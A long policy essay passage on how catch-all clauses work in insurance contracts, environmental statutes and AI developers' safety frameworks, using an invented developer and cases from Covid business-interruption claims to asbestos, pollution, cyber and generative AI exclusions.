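California's legislators could have filled the gaps in their list with a catch-all clause, a line covering any other catastrophe of similar size. With such a clause, drafters don't have to predict the next harm, but someone must later decide which harms it covers.

Catch-all clauses take three main forms. Alder, the invented developer, could use any of them:

- A general definition: "Alder will withhold any model that could cause serious harm to the public."
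- A residual item at the end of a list: "Alder will withhold any model that helps people make explosives, poisons, firearms or other dangerous items."
- A duty to look: "Before each release, Alder will search for serious risks that this policy does not name. It will treat any it finds as if the policy named them."

If a commitment relies on a general definition or a residual item, Alder can wait until a harm appears and then dispute whether the wording covers it. A duty to look for new harms also makes Alder responsible for noticing them.

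### Other things of the same kind

Catch-all clauses tend to cover less than they seem to, because of a rule of interpretation called *ejusdem generis*, Latin for "of the same kind". In *Rockliffe Hall v Travelers*, an insurance case, the English judge Cockerill (2021) quoted a textbook's version of the rule, under which, if the specific words before a general word "point to a confined meaning", the general word covers only things of the same class.

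Suppose Alder's model can write computer viruses, and someone asks whether a virus is one of the "other dangerous items". A reader who applies the rule first works out what explosives, poisons and firearms have in common. They are all physical objects people use to injure each other. The reader then asks whether a new item belongs to that class. A crossbow does, but a virus doesn't, so Alder may release the model.

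The first step is the weak point, because a list rarely shows which class its items are meant to represent. If the reader decides that the listed items are all "means of killing people", a computer virus that switches off hospital ventilators belongs in the class after all.

The stolen aeroplane in *McBoyle* raised the same problem. The theft statute covered cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane fits those words exactly. But because the listed vehicles all run on land, the Supreme Court held that Congress meant only vehicles that do. Congress added aircraft to the statute in 1945, fourteen years after the ruling.

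Without the rule, the listed items would be redundant. If "other dangerous items" meant everything dangerous, Alder wouldn't have needed to mention explosives, and it would have to withhold a model that explains how to sharpen a kitchen knife. Drafters who want the wider meaning can write "whether or not similar to the items above", or put the general word first and introduce the examples with "including". English courts usually treat a definition that begins with "means" as complete and one that begins with "includes" as open.

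### Any notifiable disease

The Covid-19 pandemic tested closed lists and catch-all clauses against the same new harm. Many British businesses had business interruption insurance, which replaces income lost when a business can't trade. It normally pays only after property is damaged, for example by fire, but insurers had sold extensions covering closures caused by disease. Some extensions listed the diseases they covered, while others covered any "notifiable disease", meaning one that doctors must report to the authorities.

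When the government closed pubs, shops and hotels in March 2020, many insurers refused to pay. Thousands of separate lawsuits would have taken years, so the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates insurers' conduct, brought a test case on behalf of policyholders. It agreed with eight insurers to put 21 sample wordings before the court. Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and Others* (2021) reports that about 700 policies from over 60 insurers were at stake, with up to 370,000 policyholders. The High Court admitted the case in June 2020 and ruled in September. The appeal went straight to the Supreme Court, which gave judgment in January 2021.

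Hardly anyone disputed that Covid-19 counted as a disease under the notifiable disease clauses. One sample policy from the insurer RSA covered "any human infectious or human contagious disease" that the authorities required people to report, except AIDS. Covid-19 fitted that definition once the government made it notifiable on 5 March 2020, whether or not it resembled cholera or measles.

The clause tied private contracts to a list that public health officials kept up to date, so the officials extended the contracts when they added to it, without having insurance in mind. The insurers had no say in what went on the list.

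The insurers relied instead on the clauses' geographic limit, which typically restricted cover to disease within 25 miles of the business. They argued that local cases had not caused the losses, because the government would have ordered a national lockdown even if nobody near a particular pub had been ill. They also argued that, compared with the cases inside the radius, those outside it were overwhelmingly the main cause.

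The UK Supreme Court's *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021) rejected both arguments. Ministers had acted on information about all the cases in the country, so each case was an equally effective cause of the lockdown. The judges compared this to twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. No single push was necessary, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody caused the fall. A business therefore only had to show that someone within the radius had Covid-19 by the time of the government measure.

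The insurers also relied on "trends clauses", which adjust a payout to reflect what the business would have earned anyway. They argued that the pandemic would have kept customers away even without a local case. The UK Supreme Court refused to let them deduct the effects of the same pandemic that had triggered the cover. This meant overruling a 2010 decision about a New Orleans hotel damaged in a hurricane. Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt, who wrote the main judgment, had both ruled for the insurer in that dispute, one as the judge and the other as an arbitrator.

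The argument that the losses would have happened anyway would have made the clauses nearly useless in a pandemic. The further a disease spread, the smaller the share of cases within the radius any one policy covered, so cover would have shrunk as the harm grew. But the insurers had a reasonable complaint. In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021), one of them, QBE, argued that courts should look for what the parties intended when they signed, and should not stretch a contract to fit unprecedented events. QBE also warned of a "postcode lottery", in which a business's claim for losses from a national lockdown depended on whether one sick person had come within 25 miles.

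Insurers did pay, but slowly. According to the FCA's *Business interruption insurance test case* (2023), they had accepted 43,027 claims by March 2023, three years after the first lockdown. They had settled 36,904 of them for about £1.41 billion, an average of about £38,000, and had made interim payments of £295 million on another 1,074. The figures exclude contracts for large risks and insurers with only a few claims.

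### A list of 34 diseases

Rockliffe Hall, a hotel in County Durham, had an insurance policy that covered closures caused by "Infectious Disease". The policy said that this "means" 34 listed diseases, from cholera to whooping cough. Covid-19 wasn't among them, and the hotel's claim for the maximum of £250,000 failed.

The hotel mainly argued that the list included "plague", which can mean any deadly epidemic. Cockerill found this "fanciful in the extreme". Plague appeared among cholera, smallpox and typhus, so an ordinary reader would take it as the name of a particular disease. If it meant every serious epidemic, most of the other entries would be redundant. The hotel also argued that Covid-19 could cause encephalitis, which was on the list. The judge replied that, by this reasoning, an outbreak of sniffles would count as an outbreak of encephalitis if one patient in 5,000 developed it.

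Finally, the hotel asked the court to treat the list as a set of examples and add any disease reasonably similar to them, in effect asking for a catch-all item that the insurer had not written. Cockerill refused, observing that the policy had no "future-looking" catch-all wording, and decided the case without a full trial. The judge mentioned that *ejusdem generis* also favoured the insurer but gave it no weight, relying instead on the word "means" and the names around "plague".

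Another RSA policy in the test case combined the two approaches. It listed diseases by name and added any that the authorities later made notifiable, with cover backdated to the first outbreak. Customers could see from the names what the policy was mainly for, and the official list extended the cover to new diseases.

### Direct physical loss

Many American businesses had all-risks policies, which can cover a cause of loss that nobody had heard of when the insurer wrote them. But these policies typically pay only for "direct physical loss of or damage to" property, and most judges decided that a restaurant closed by a government order had suffered neither, because its property was still there and undamaged.

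Businesses filed more than 2,000 lawsuits over such losses, according to a tracker run by the University of Pennsylvania's law school. Insurers won most of the rulings, including nearly all of those in the federal appeals courts. In 2022, the highest court in Massachusetts held in *Verveine Corp. v. Strathmore* that physical loss requires some physical alteration of the property. Many policies also excluded viruses, so some businesses would have lost even if courts had read "physical loss" more broadly.

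North Carolina's Supreme Court disagreed in December 2024. It held that a reasonable policyholder could take "direct physical loss" to include losing the use of a dining room, and it resolved the ambiguity against the insurer, which wrote the policy. This seems a fair reading of "loss", particularly since the policy mentions "damage" separately, but few other courts accepted it.

The English disease clauses and the American all-risks policies both had catch-all wording that covered a new virus. In each case, the parties instead disputed a narrower part of the same sentence. A drafter who writes "any cause" or "any disease" therefore needs to check every other condition in the clause. If Alder promised to act on "any risk of property damage from its models", the promise would leave the cause open but still exclude delusions, because a delusion doesn't damage property.

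### Any air pollutant

The Clean Air Act's list of hazardous pollutants grew slowly, but the Act also contains a very broad catch-all definition. Section 302 defines an air pollutant as "any air pollution agent or combination of such agents", including any physical or chemical substance that enters the outdoor air. Section 202(a) requires the EPA to set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that the agency's head judges to contribute to pollution that may reasonably be expected to endanger public health or welfare.

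In 1999, a group of environmental organisations asked the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars under section 202(a). The agency refused in 2003, saying that it had no power to regulate greenhouse gases and that doing so would be unwise even if it did. Massachusetts and other states joined the organisations in challenging the refusal.

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. The majority accepted that Congress might not have known about global warming when it wrote the law, but thought Congress had used broad words so that new scientific knowledge would not make the law obsolete. Justice Scalia objected in dissent that everything airborne would now count as a pollutant.

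The ruling settled what the definition covered, but it didn't order the EPA to regulate anything. Section 202(a) requires regulation only once the agency judges that a pollutant endangers people, and the court required only that the EPA base its decision on the statute. The agency made that judgment, known as the endangerment finding, in December 2009, after a change of president. Its first greenhouse gas standards applied to cars of model year 2012. The finding came ten years after the petition, about as long as it took to add 1-bromopropane to the list of hazardous pollutants.

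The broad definition also caused trouble elsewhere in the Act. Factories and other sites needed permits if they emitted more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, thresholds that make sense for sulphur dioxide or soot. But sites emit far more carbon dioxide than that, and the EPA estimated that the number needing operating permits would rise from fewer than 15,000 to about 6 million. The agency tried to raise the thresholds for greenhouse gases, but the Supreme Court held in 2014 that it could not change the thresholds Congress had set and that "air pollutant" had a narrower meaning in the permit rules. A catch-all definition can cover new harms for which the drafters' thresholds are unsuitable, because they chose those thresholds for the harms they knew.

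On 12 February 2026, the EPA issued a rule that rescinded the endangerment finding and repealed all greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks, going back to model year 2012 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *American Public Health Association v. EPA*). According to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), the EPA now argues that section 202(a) covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, so greenhouse gases are not "pollutants" under that section. It also argues that vehicle emissions do not on their own cause or contribute to a danger, and that it must consider the cost and effectiveness of regulation before finding a danger. The agency adds that significant regulation of greenhouse gases needs explicit approval from Congress, an argument that draws on later Supreme Court limits on agencies (Loyola University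 Chicago, *Environmental Groups Challenge EPA's Rescission of Greenhouse Gas Regulations*).

The first of these arguments resembles *ejusdem generis*. The EPA reads the statute in light of the smog Congress had in mind and concludes that "any" pollutant means any pollutant of that sort. The challengers reply that the Supreme Court already answered this question in 2007.

A coalition of 17 health and environmental organisations sued on 18 February 2026, according to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). Eighteen young people filed a separate case the same day, and an association of electric transport companies followed two days later, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. Massachusetts, California and other states sued in March. In April, 16 health and environmental groups, many of which were also suing, asked the EPA itself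 to reconsider. Some challengers asked the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and the EPA opposed that request in June (Climate Litigation Database). The litigation was still pending on 19 November, according to *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026).

Under section 202(a), the EPA "shall" set standards once it has made its finding. The EPA avoided this duty by withdrawing the finding. It had tried the same thing with perchlorate in drinking water, but the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the drinking water law didn't allow it. The same court will now decide whether the Clean Air Act does. Drafters who want a catch-all clause to have a lasting effect should therefore say whether a finding can be reversed, and on what evidence.

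### Imminent hazards

A catch-all clause can also give someone the power to act in an emergency. Under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976, the main US law on waste, the EPA lists hazardous wastes and sets detailed rules for handling them. Section 7003 lets the agency act without waiting for a listing. If the handling or disposal of any solid or hazardous waste "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment to health or the environment", the EPA can order those who contributed to it to stop or clean up, or take them to court.

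The trigger is easier to meet than it sounds. The words "may present" allow the EPA to act on a risk before anyone has proved harm, and courts have read "imminent" as applying to the threat rather than the injury. So chemicals leaking towards a well can qualify even if nobody will fall ill for years.

The Safe Drinking Water Act gives the EPA a similar power, which it used on PFOA, the chemical that took 14½ years to get from the candidate list to a final limit. In 2006, three years before PFOA became a candidate for regulation, the agency and DuPont agreed on an order covering the area around a DuPont plant in West Virginia. DuPont had to offer water treatment or another source of water to people whose supply contained at least 0.5 parts per billion of PFOA.

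The power helped people near one factory but did nothing for those drinking PFOA elsewhere. The threshold was also 125 times the limit the EPA set in 2024. Emergency powers like this are quick because they deal with one site and one company at a time. They are also optional. Under Section 7003 the EPA "may" act, so no one can count on it to do so. These powers work best as a stopgap until the slower procedure for listing a harm is finished.

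### The EU's duty to look

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, for example by requesting information or recalling a model.

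The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on systemic risk, requires companies that sign it to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also search for other risks, in three steps.

First, the company compiles a list of risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code gives examples, such as major accidents and risks to public mental health, economic security and animal welfare, as well as concentration of power. The company must consider what it has learned from monitoring its models, from serious incidents and near misses, and from the EU's AI Office. Second, it analyses the nature and sources of each risk, such as how quickly the harm could occur and whether anyone could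 reverse it. Third, it decides which of the risks are systemic.

Most candidates will probably fail the third step. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. Even if Alder conceded that its model draws users into delusions and that public mental health is on the code's list of examples, it could argue that older, weaker chatbots do the same, so the risk isn't specific to advanced models.

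The code makes arguments from similarity harder. Signatories accept that they should read it in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. They also accept that, in cases of doubt, they should interpret the list of risks in good faith according to how likely and severe the harm is. The glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum set that is "indicative of further items". This definition stops a company from treating the examples as a complete list, though it doesn't rule out an argument from similarity altogether.

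METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based on the code, adds a useful requirement that its invented developer publish the risks it considered for each model and its reasons for including or excluding each one. Outsiders could then see that Alder had thought about delusions and why it had left them out.

### What a developer must do with a fifth risk

Suppose a developer discovers that thousands of copies of its new model, each legally trading shares for a different customer, tend to sell at the same moment and could crash a stock market. Older models can't trade well enough to do this. The danger involves no weapon, hacking or propaganda, and the model hasn't escaped anyone's control.

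Under the EU code, the developer would have to treat this almost exactly like the four specified risks. It must describe scenarios in which the crash might happen, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must also define levels of risk in advance and say which are acceptable. The one difference is that these levels must be measurable for the four specified risks, but for any other risk the developer may use different criteria if measurable levels aren't suitable. The code therefore covers risks that are hard to measure, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a risk to be measurable before it can become a Tracked Category.

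If the risk is unacceptable, the developer may not go ahead with developing, selling or using the model until it has fixed the problem. It may have to restrict or recall a model already on the market. The developer sets its own standard for acceptable risk but must justify it to the AI Office.

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly as a public summary of how it follows the code. The framework's definition of systemic risk is open-ended: it "includes" foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, such as more than $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A market crash could easily cost that much. OpenAI also promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, and it doesn't limit that promise to particular harms.

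The procedure covers fewer harms than the definition. OpenAI says that the definition "currently addresses" four categories, the same four as in the code, and that it decides whether to accept a risk by reviewing the levels it has set for each category. For a market crash, it would have no levels to review. Various executives and safety staff could propose adding it, and OpenAI's legal department would oversee the change. The company would publish a material update, with its reasons, within 30 days of making it. But apart from requiring a general assessment at least once a year, the framework sets no deadline for making the update after someone finds a new risk. The version that OpenAI gives to the AI Office may contain more detail. The public version restores some of what OpenAI lost when it dropped its workstream on "unknown unknowns", but it doesn't explain what would happen after someone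 identified a new risk.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, addresses "catastrophic risk", a general term that the company uses "in its plain meaning" instead of adopting a definition from any statute. It gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. The policy therefore has no closed set of pathways like California's, and no threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion.

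Reading the policy's terms by their plain meaning makes it flexible about the type of harm, but its examples set a very high bar for the size. A crash that spread through the world's banks might count as destabilising a global system. A crash that erased a few billion dollars and reversed within days presumably would not, although it could meet OpenAI's threshold. Anthropic says it addresses lesser harms in other policies and the statutory definitions in separate documents.

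If Anthropic did judge the crash to be catastrophic, its main duty would be to write about it in the Risk Report it publishes every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic must explain how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess, and must cover at least the threats the policy names: chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research. For every threat it includes, it must analyse the risk remaining after its safeguards, then explain whether the benefits justify the risks overall. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether that analysis is adequate and whether to go ahead. The officer also makes the judgment calls on what the policy means.

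Anthropic must therefore disclose and defend its decision, but nothing in this procedure automatically stops a release. Anthropic makes a stricter promise for the case where it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed to get that argument. Because this promise refers to catastrophic risk in general, it would also cover an unlisted danger.

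The EU code is the most demanding of the three once a developer has classified a risk as systemic, which gives developers a reason not to classify risks that way, or not to look very hard for them. To counter this, the code requires open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour and access for independent evaluators, and companies must consider any relevant information that the AI Office sends them. An official could therefore alert every signatory to a new harm at once, much as the British government added Covid-19 to the diseases insurers had to recognise by making it notifiable. The developers would only have to take the information into account, though, whereas insurers had to accept the government's list.

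The AI Office would also have to spot the harm. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission text praised the office's staff in an accompanying statement, but warned that "it is nobody's job" there to scan the frontier of AI development and consider what it means for the office's work. They recommended setting up a foresight unit to do so.

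## Broad wording that covered unpriced harms, and the exclusions that followed

Under the EU code, developers have a reason to recognise as few risks as possible. Insurers have a similar reason to keep their wording narrow, but for much of the twentieth century they sold very broad policies anyway, and more than once they had to pay for harms they had never priced. The same cycle tends to follow:

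1. Insurers sell broad wording, such as cover for any accidental injury.
2. A harm that nobody priced causes large losses, and customers claim for them.
3. Insurers refuse to pay, and a court rules that the wording covers the harm.
4. At renewal, insurers add an exclusion.
5. Some insurers sell separate cover for the excluded harm at its own price. If none do, customers bear the risk themselves.

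How much customers gain from the broad wording depends on whether the exclusion reaches back to harms that have already happened.

### Which year's policy pays

An occurrence policy covers injury or damage that happens during the policy period, even if the victim sues decades later. A claims-made policy covers claims that people bring during the policy period, usually only if the events behind them happened after a stated date.

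Suppose Alder has bought liability insurance every year since 2024, and its insurer adds an AI exclusion in 2027. In 2028, a user sues Alder over an injury that happened in 2025. If Alder bought occurrence policies, the 2025 policy applies, even if Alder has since switched insurers, and the 2027 exclusion doesn't affect it. If Alder bought claims-made policies, the 2028 policy applies and its exclusion leaves Alder uncovered, unless Alder had warned an earlier insurer of the problem in time or paid for a longer reporting period.

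Insurers therefore find occurrence policies much harder to escape. In 1986, after insurers had lost heavily on asbestos and pollution, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard American policies, introduced a claims-made version of its general liability policy. Most businesses still buy the occurrence version.

### Asbestos

General liability insurance pays when a business must compensate people for injuring them or damaging their property. Keene Corporation, which made asbestos insulation from 1948 to 1972, had bought such policies from four insurers. By 1981, it faced more than 6,000 lawsuits, mostly from insulation installers or their families. The plaintiffs alleged that years of breathing asbestos fibres had caused lung disease and cancer.

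Keene's policies covered bodily injury from an "occurrence", which included "injurious exposure to conditions". Asbestos disease clearly fitted that wording, but the wording didn't settle which year's policy should pay. A worker might inhale fibres in 1965, develop scarred lungs during the 1970s and get a diagnosis in 1979. Three of the insurers argued that the injury happened only when the disease became apparent. The fourth, Hartford, argued that it happened on inhalation, and wanted to split the bill by the number of years of exposure within each policy.

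In *Keene Corporation v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., read the policies more broadly than any of the insurers wanted, holding that inhalation, the disease's development and its appearance all triggered cover. Any insurer whose policy was in force at any of those stages owed Keene the full amount, up to the policy's limit, and could then seek contributions from the others. Keene could choose which policy to use for each injury but couldn't add the policies' limits together.

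Insurers had stopped selling adequate asbestos cover from about 1976, when the danger became widely known, but thousands of people who had already inhaled the fibres would fall ill later. The judges were partly worried that if policies covered only disease that appeared while they were in force, insurers could avoid most of the cost by leaving the market. The D.C. Circuit refused to let insurers use their new knowledge "to shift a covered risk back to the insured".

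Hartford complained that Keene would get cover it had never paid for. Judge Wald, who agreed with only part of the ruling, thought Keene should bear a share of the cost for the years when it had no insurance. The majority replied that in each policy the insurer had promised to free Keene of all liability for injuries it could not have known about. Courts in several states have since chosen to divide the cost by years. Even so, Coverage Opinions' *Happy 40th B-day To Keene* credits the decision with making long-expired policies available.

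Exclusions could not remove coverage from those policies. AstenJohnson, a manufacturer of asbestos felts, bought $52 million of liability insurance in 1981 and 1982 that already carried an exclusion of this kind, according to a later appeal opinion by Judge Stapleton. But American insurers went on paying under older policies for decades. The credit rating agency AM Best raised its estimate of their eventual asbestos losses by $15 billion, to $100 billion, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Asbestos loss estimate rises to $100 billion for US carriers* (2016). AM Best's *Asbestos & Environmental Reserves Continue on a Steady Decline* (2025) kept the estimate at $100 billion and reported that insurers had booked another $1.5 billion of asbestos losses in 2024, 37% more than the year before.

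Insurers were slow to put money aside. KCIC, a consultancy, notes that in 1994 their payments and reserves covered only 33% of what AM Best estimated they would owe for asbestos and environmental claims. At Lloyd's of London, a market where wealthy individuals called Names backed insurance with everything they owned, these American claims helped cause losses of about £8 billion for 1988 to 1992, which ruined many Names. In 1996, Lloyd's moved its liabilities from 1992 and earlier into a new company, Equitas, so that the rest of the market could keep operating. In 2006, Berkshire Hathaway agreed to take on the remaining claims, with up to $7 billion of cover beyond Equitas's own reserves.

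Keene's victory had limits too. The company used up most of its insurance and filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

### Pollution

Before 1966, standard American liability policies covered injury "caused by accident", and insurers and customers often argued over whether slow damage counted. The industry then switched to "occurrence", which could include gradual exposure. Within a few years, oil spills and new environmental laws made this broader coverage look expensive.

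Insurers began to exclude pollution in 1970, and the exclusion became part of the standard policy in 1973. It had an exception for discharges that were "sudden and accidental". A burst tank was covered, but it was unclear whether a tank that had leaked unnoticed for ten years was too. Insurers argued that "sudden" meant quick, while customers argued that it meant unexpected, as it can in ordinary English. State courts split between the two readings.

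The argument became much more valuable in 1980, when Congress passed the Superfund law. It made companies pay to clean up old waste sites, including sites where dumping had been legal. Insurers could not have allowed for this liability when they priced policies in the 1960s and 1970s.

In 1970, insurers had told state regulators that the exclusion merely clarified existing cover, so they did not need to cut their prices. Because of that statement, New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to apply the exclusion as written when it decided *Morton International v. General Accident* (1993), and limited it to customers who had polluted intentionally.

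In 1985 and 1986, insurers replaced the exclusion with one that lawyers call "absolute". The new version dropped the exception for sudden accidents and defined a pollutant as almost any irritant or contaminant, including smoke, fumes and chemicals. AM Best estimates the industry's eventual environmental losses at $46 billion, much of it under policies written before that change.

The absolute exclusion had the opposite fault. When a faulty furnace leaked carbon monoxide into an Illinois office building, the insurer refused to pay because carbon monoxide is a pollutant. In 1997 the state's Supreme Court accepted that the exclusion's literal wording covered the leak, but limited the exclusion to traditional environmental pollution. Some other states apply the wording literally. An exclusion drafted in a hurry can remove cover for familiar accidents as well as the harm that alarmed the insurer.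 Businesses can now buy separate pollution policies, which are often claims-made and limited to named sites.

### Silent cyber

On 27 June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. The American and British governments blamed Russia's military, and the White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. The drug company Merck lost the use of some 40,000 computers and claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers.

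Merck's all-risks policies covered damage to data and software. Its insurers relied on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, noting that insurers had seen cyberattacks become common but had not changed the old war wording. An appeals court agreed in May 2023 that the exclusion did not cover an attack on a company's computers far from any military action. By then, the insurers still fighting the claim accounted for about $700 million of it. They settled in January 2024, shortly before New Jersey's Supreme Court was due to hear the case.

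In July 2019, before those rulings, Lloyd's told its insurers to end silent cover by stating whether each policy included or excluded cyber losses. The rule applied to property policies from January 2020 and to other types in stages until 2021. Insurers could still offer broad cyber cover, but they had to do so deliberately, and they could charge for it.

Even policies written specifically to cover cyber losses turned out to need exclusions. In August 2022, Lloyd's required separate cyber policies starting or renewing from 31 March 2023 to exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that badly damage a country's ability to function or defend itself. Lloyd's was concerned that a single attack could hit so many customers that insurers could not pay them all. Policies also had to state how the parties would decide which state was behind an attack, which can take intelligence agencies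 months.

This cycle probably ended better for customers than the other two. They lost some cover they had never knowingly bought, but many could replace it in the existing cyber insurance market.

### Generative AI

Insurers have started to exclude AI before any comparable run of claims or rulings. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, describes the same pattern as with silent cyber, but on a faster timeline. One reason for insurers' concern, Lyons writes, is that a faulty AI inspection system on a production line could approve thousands of defective products before anyone noticed, and insurers have few past losses from which to estimate the cost.

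ISO, which belongs to the data company Verisk, published optional exclusions for use from January 2026. The broadest general liability form, CG 40 47, removes cover for "'bodily injury' or 'property damage' arising out of 'generative artificial intelligence'". It also does so for "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and some copyright claims. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to policies covering products and completed work. All three forms define generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create "content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video and code (PropertyCasualty360, 2025). Verisk based this definition on those from government sources and insurance regulators, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative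 AI Exposures*.

Suppose a builder asks a chatbot how far apart to space the beams under a deck and does the rest of the job without AI. The deck collapses and breaks a guest's leg. The guest sues, blaming both the spacing and the undersized bolts the builder chose.

The broken leg is a bodily injury and the chatbot fits the definition, so the dispute is about "arising out of". *What construction companies should know*, from the broker Gallagher, warns that the exclusion may apply even if AI was only one contributing factor. On that reading, the insurer owes nothing if the spacing played any part. However, the law blog Policyholder Pulse notes that courts have refused to apply such phrases where the injury could have happened anyway. An insurer must also generally defend a whole lawsuit if any claim in it might be covered, so the builder's insurer would probably have to pay for a lawyer because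 of the bolts. Whether it paid the guest might depend on what the trial showed about the cause of the injury.

The word "responses" could make the exclusion broader than its title suggests. Suppose the builder had used an engineering program that was trained on past designs and returned a single number. Few people would call that program generative AI, but the number is arguably a response.

An occurrence policy covers only injuries that happen during the policy period. If the builder finished the deck in 2025 and it collapsed in 2027, the 2025 policy would not cover the injury, and the exclusion in the 2027 policy would apply even though the work was done before the exclusion existed. Keene's older policies applied because the court treated the worker's first breath of asbestos as part of the injury, whereas a deck with badly spaced beams injures nobody until it falls.

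PropertyCasualty360's analysis describes the forms as clarifying that general liability policies were never intended to cover AI injuries, but acknowledges that adding them will generally reduce cover. The 1970 pollution exclusion had the same inconsistency. A customer with an older policy could use that admission to argue that the policy covers AI, much as New Jersey's court used the insurers' statements about pollution against them.

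Some insurers have gone further than ISO. W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies that removes cover for claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by any person or entity. The exclusion applies even if the customer never used AI. For example, a company that paid a fraudster after a fake video call could lose its cover because the fraudster used AI.

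Insurers have filed many of these exclusions, but it is harder to tell how many customers have them. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 4,078 state filing records by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, of which 2,369 were in force. The count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, and a record means only that an insurer is allowed to use the exclusion in that state, not that it does. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who expects actual use to become clear only as policies are renewed. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September.

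The market for separate AI cover is small. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's, that pay when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Such cover is easier to price because the insurer can test the tool first. Some British insurers are adding explicit AI cover to their ordinary policies, while American ones remain focused on exclusions (Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*). Trades Coverage found no American replacement among "admitted" products, those sold by state-licensed insurers under the state's rules for policy forms. For now, AI exclusions are more likely to leave a gap than ISO's exclusion of cyber risks from general liability was, because businesses could already buy cyber insurance at that time.

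An AI developer may be uninsured even without an exclusion. *How CGL Policies May Respond To Novel AI Psychosis Claims*, an article from the law firm Wiley, expects lawsuits over chatbots and delusions to cause disputes across many types of insurance. One obstacle to coverage is the word "accident". Recamara (2026) reports in *Meta's insurers already won't defend it* that a Delaware court ruled that Meta's insurers need not pay to defend it against claims over the design of its platforms. *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities*, from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, explains that the court did not consider the harm an accident because Meta had intended to maximise engagement. Barnes & Thornburg objects that every manufacturer designs its products intentionally. Keene, for example, intentionally put asbestos in its insulation. If other courts follow the Delaware ruling,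 Alder could lose a claim over delusions because it intended its chatbot to be engaging.

### Anthropic's insiders

Insurers can normally narrow their promises only for future policies, and in most American states they must also file the new wording with a regulator. An AI developer that narrows its framework withdraws the old promise for existing models as well as future ones.

Anthropic did this in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required a set of protections called the ASL-3 Security Standard once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. The standard was meant to stop attackers from stealing the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Its list of covered attackers included criminal hackers, corporate spies and "internal employees".

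Version 2.2, effective 14 May, kept "internal employees" on the list but added a footnote that committed Anthropic to guarding against "basic insider risk" and removed "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" from the standard's coverage. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to.

The footnote defines a "sophisticated" insider as anyone who has continuing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Because the definition depends on access rather than skill, it includes an ordinary engineer with the right permissions but may exclude a skilled hacker in the sales department. The definitions also overlap, since someone who has no access now but could request it fits both. The policy leaves such questions to Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Officer.

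The policy leaves out state programs that target Anthropic, including through compromised insiders, because Anthropic expects further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This makes some sense, since a government with its own weapons scientists gains less from a chatbot than an amateur does. The reasoning is less convincing for a disgruntled engineer, who might sell the weights to anyone. The footnote gives no separate reason for leaving out insiders like that, but Anthropic promises to improve protections as it prepares for higher security levels.

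Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised the change soon afterwards. Anthropic had called it minor, reasoning that theft of the weights contributed little to the risks that triggered the standard. Greenblatt replied that a large share of technical staff might have the relevant access, and that Anthropic hadn't disclosed how many did. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its own engineers from taking the weights may also struggle to stop organised criminals, who were still on the list. A 2024 report on securing model weights by the research organisation RAND puts insiders and cybercrime syndicates in the same class of attacker, and Anthropic's policy cites that report as guidance.

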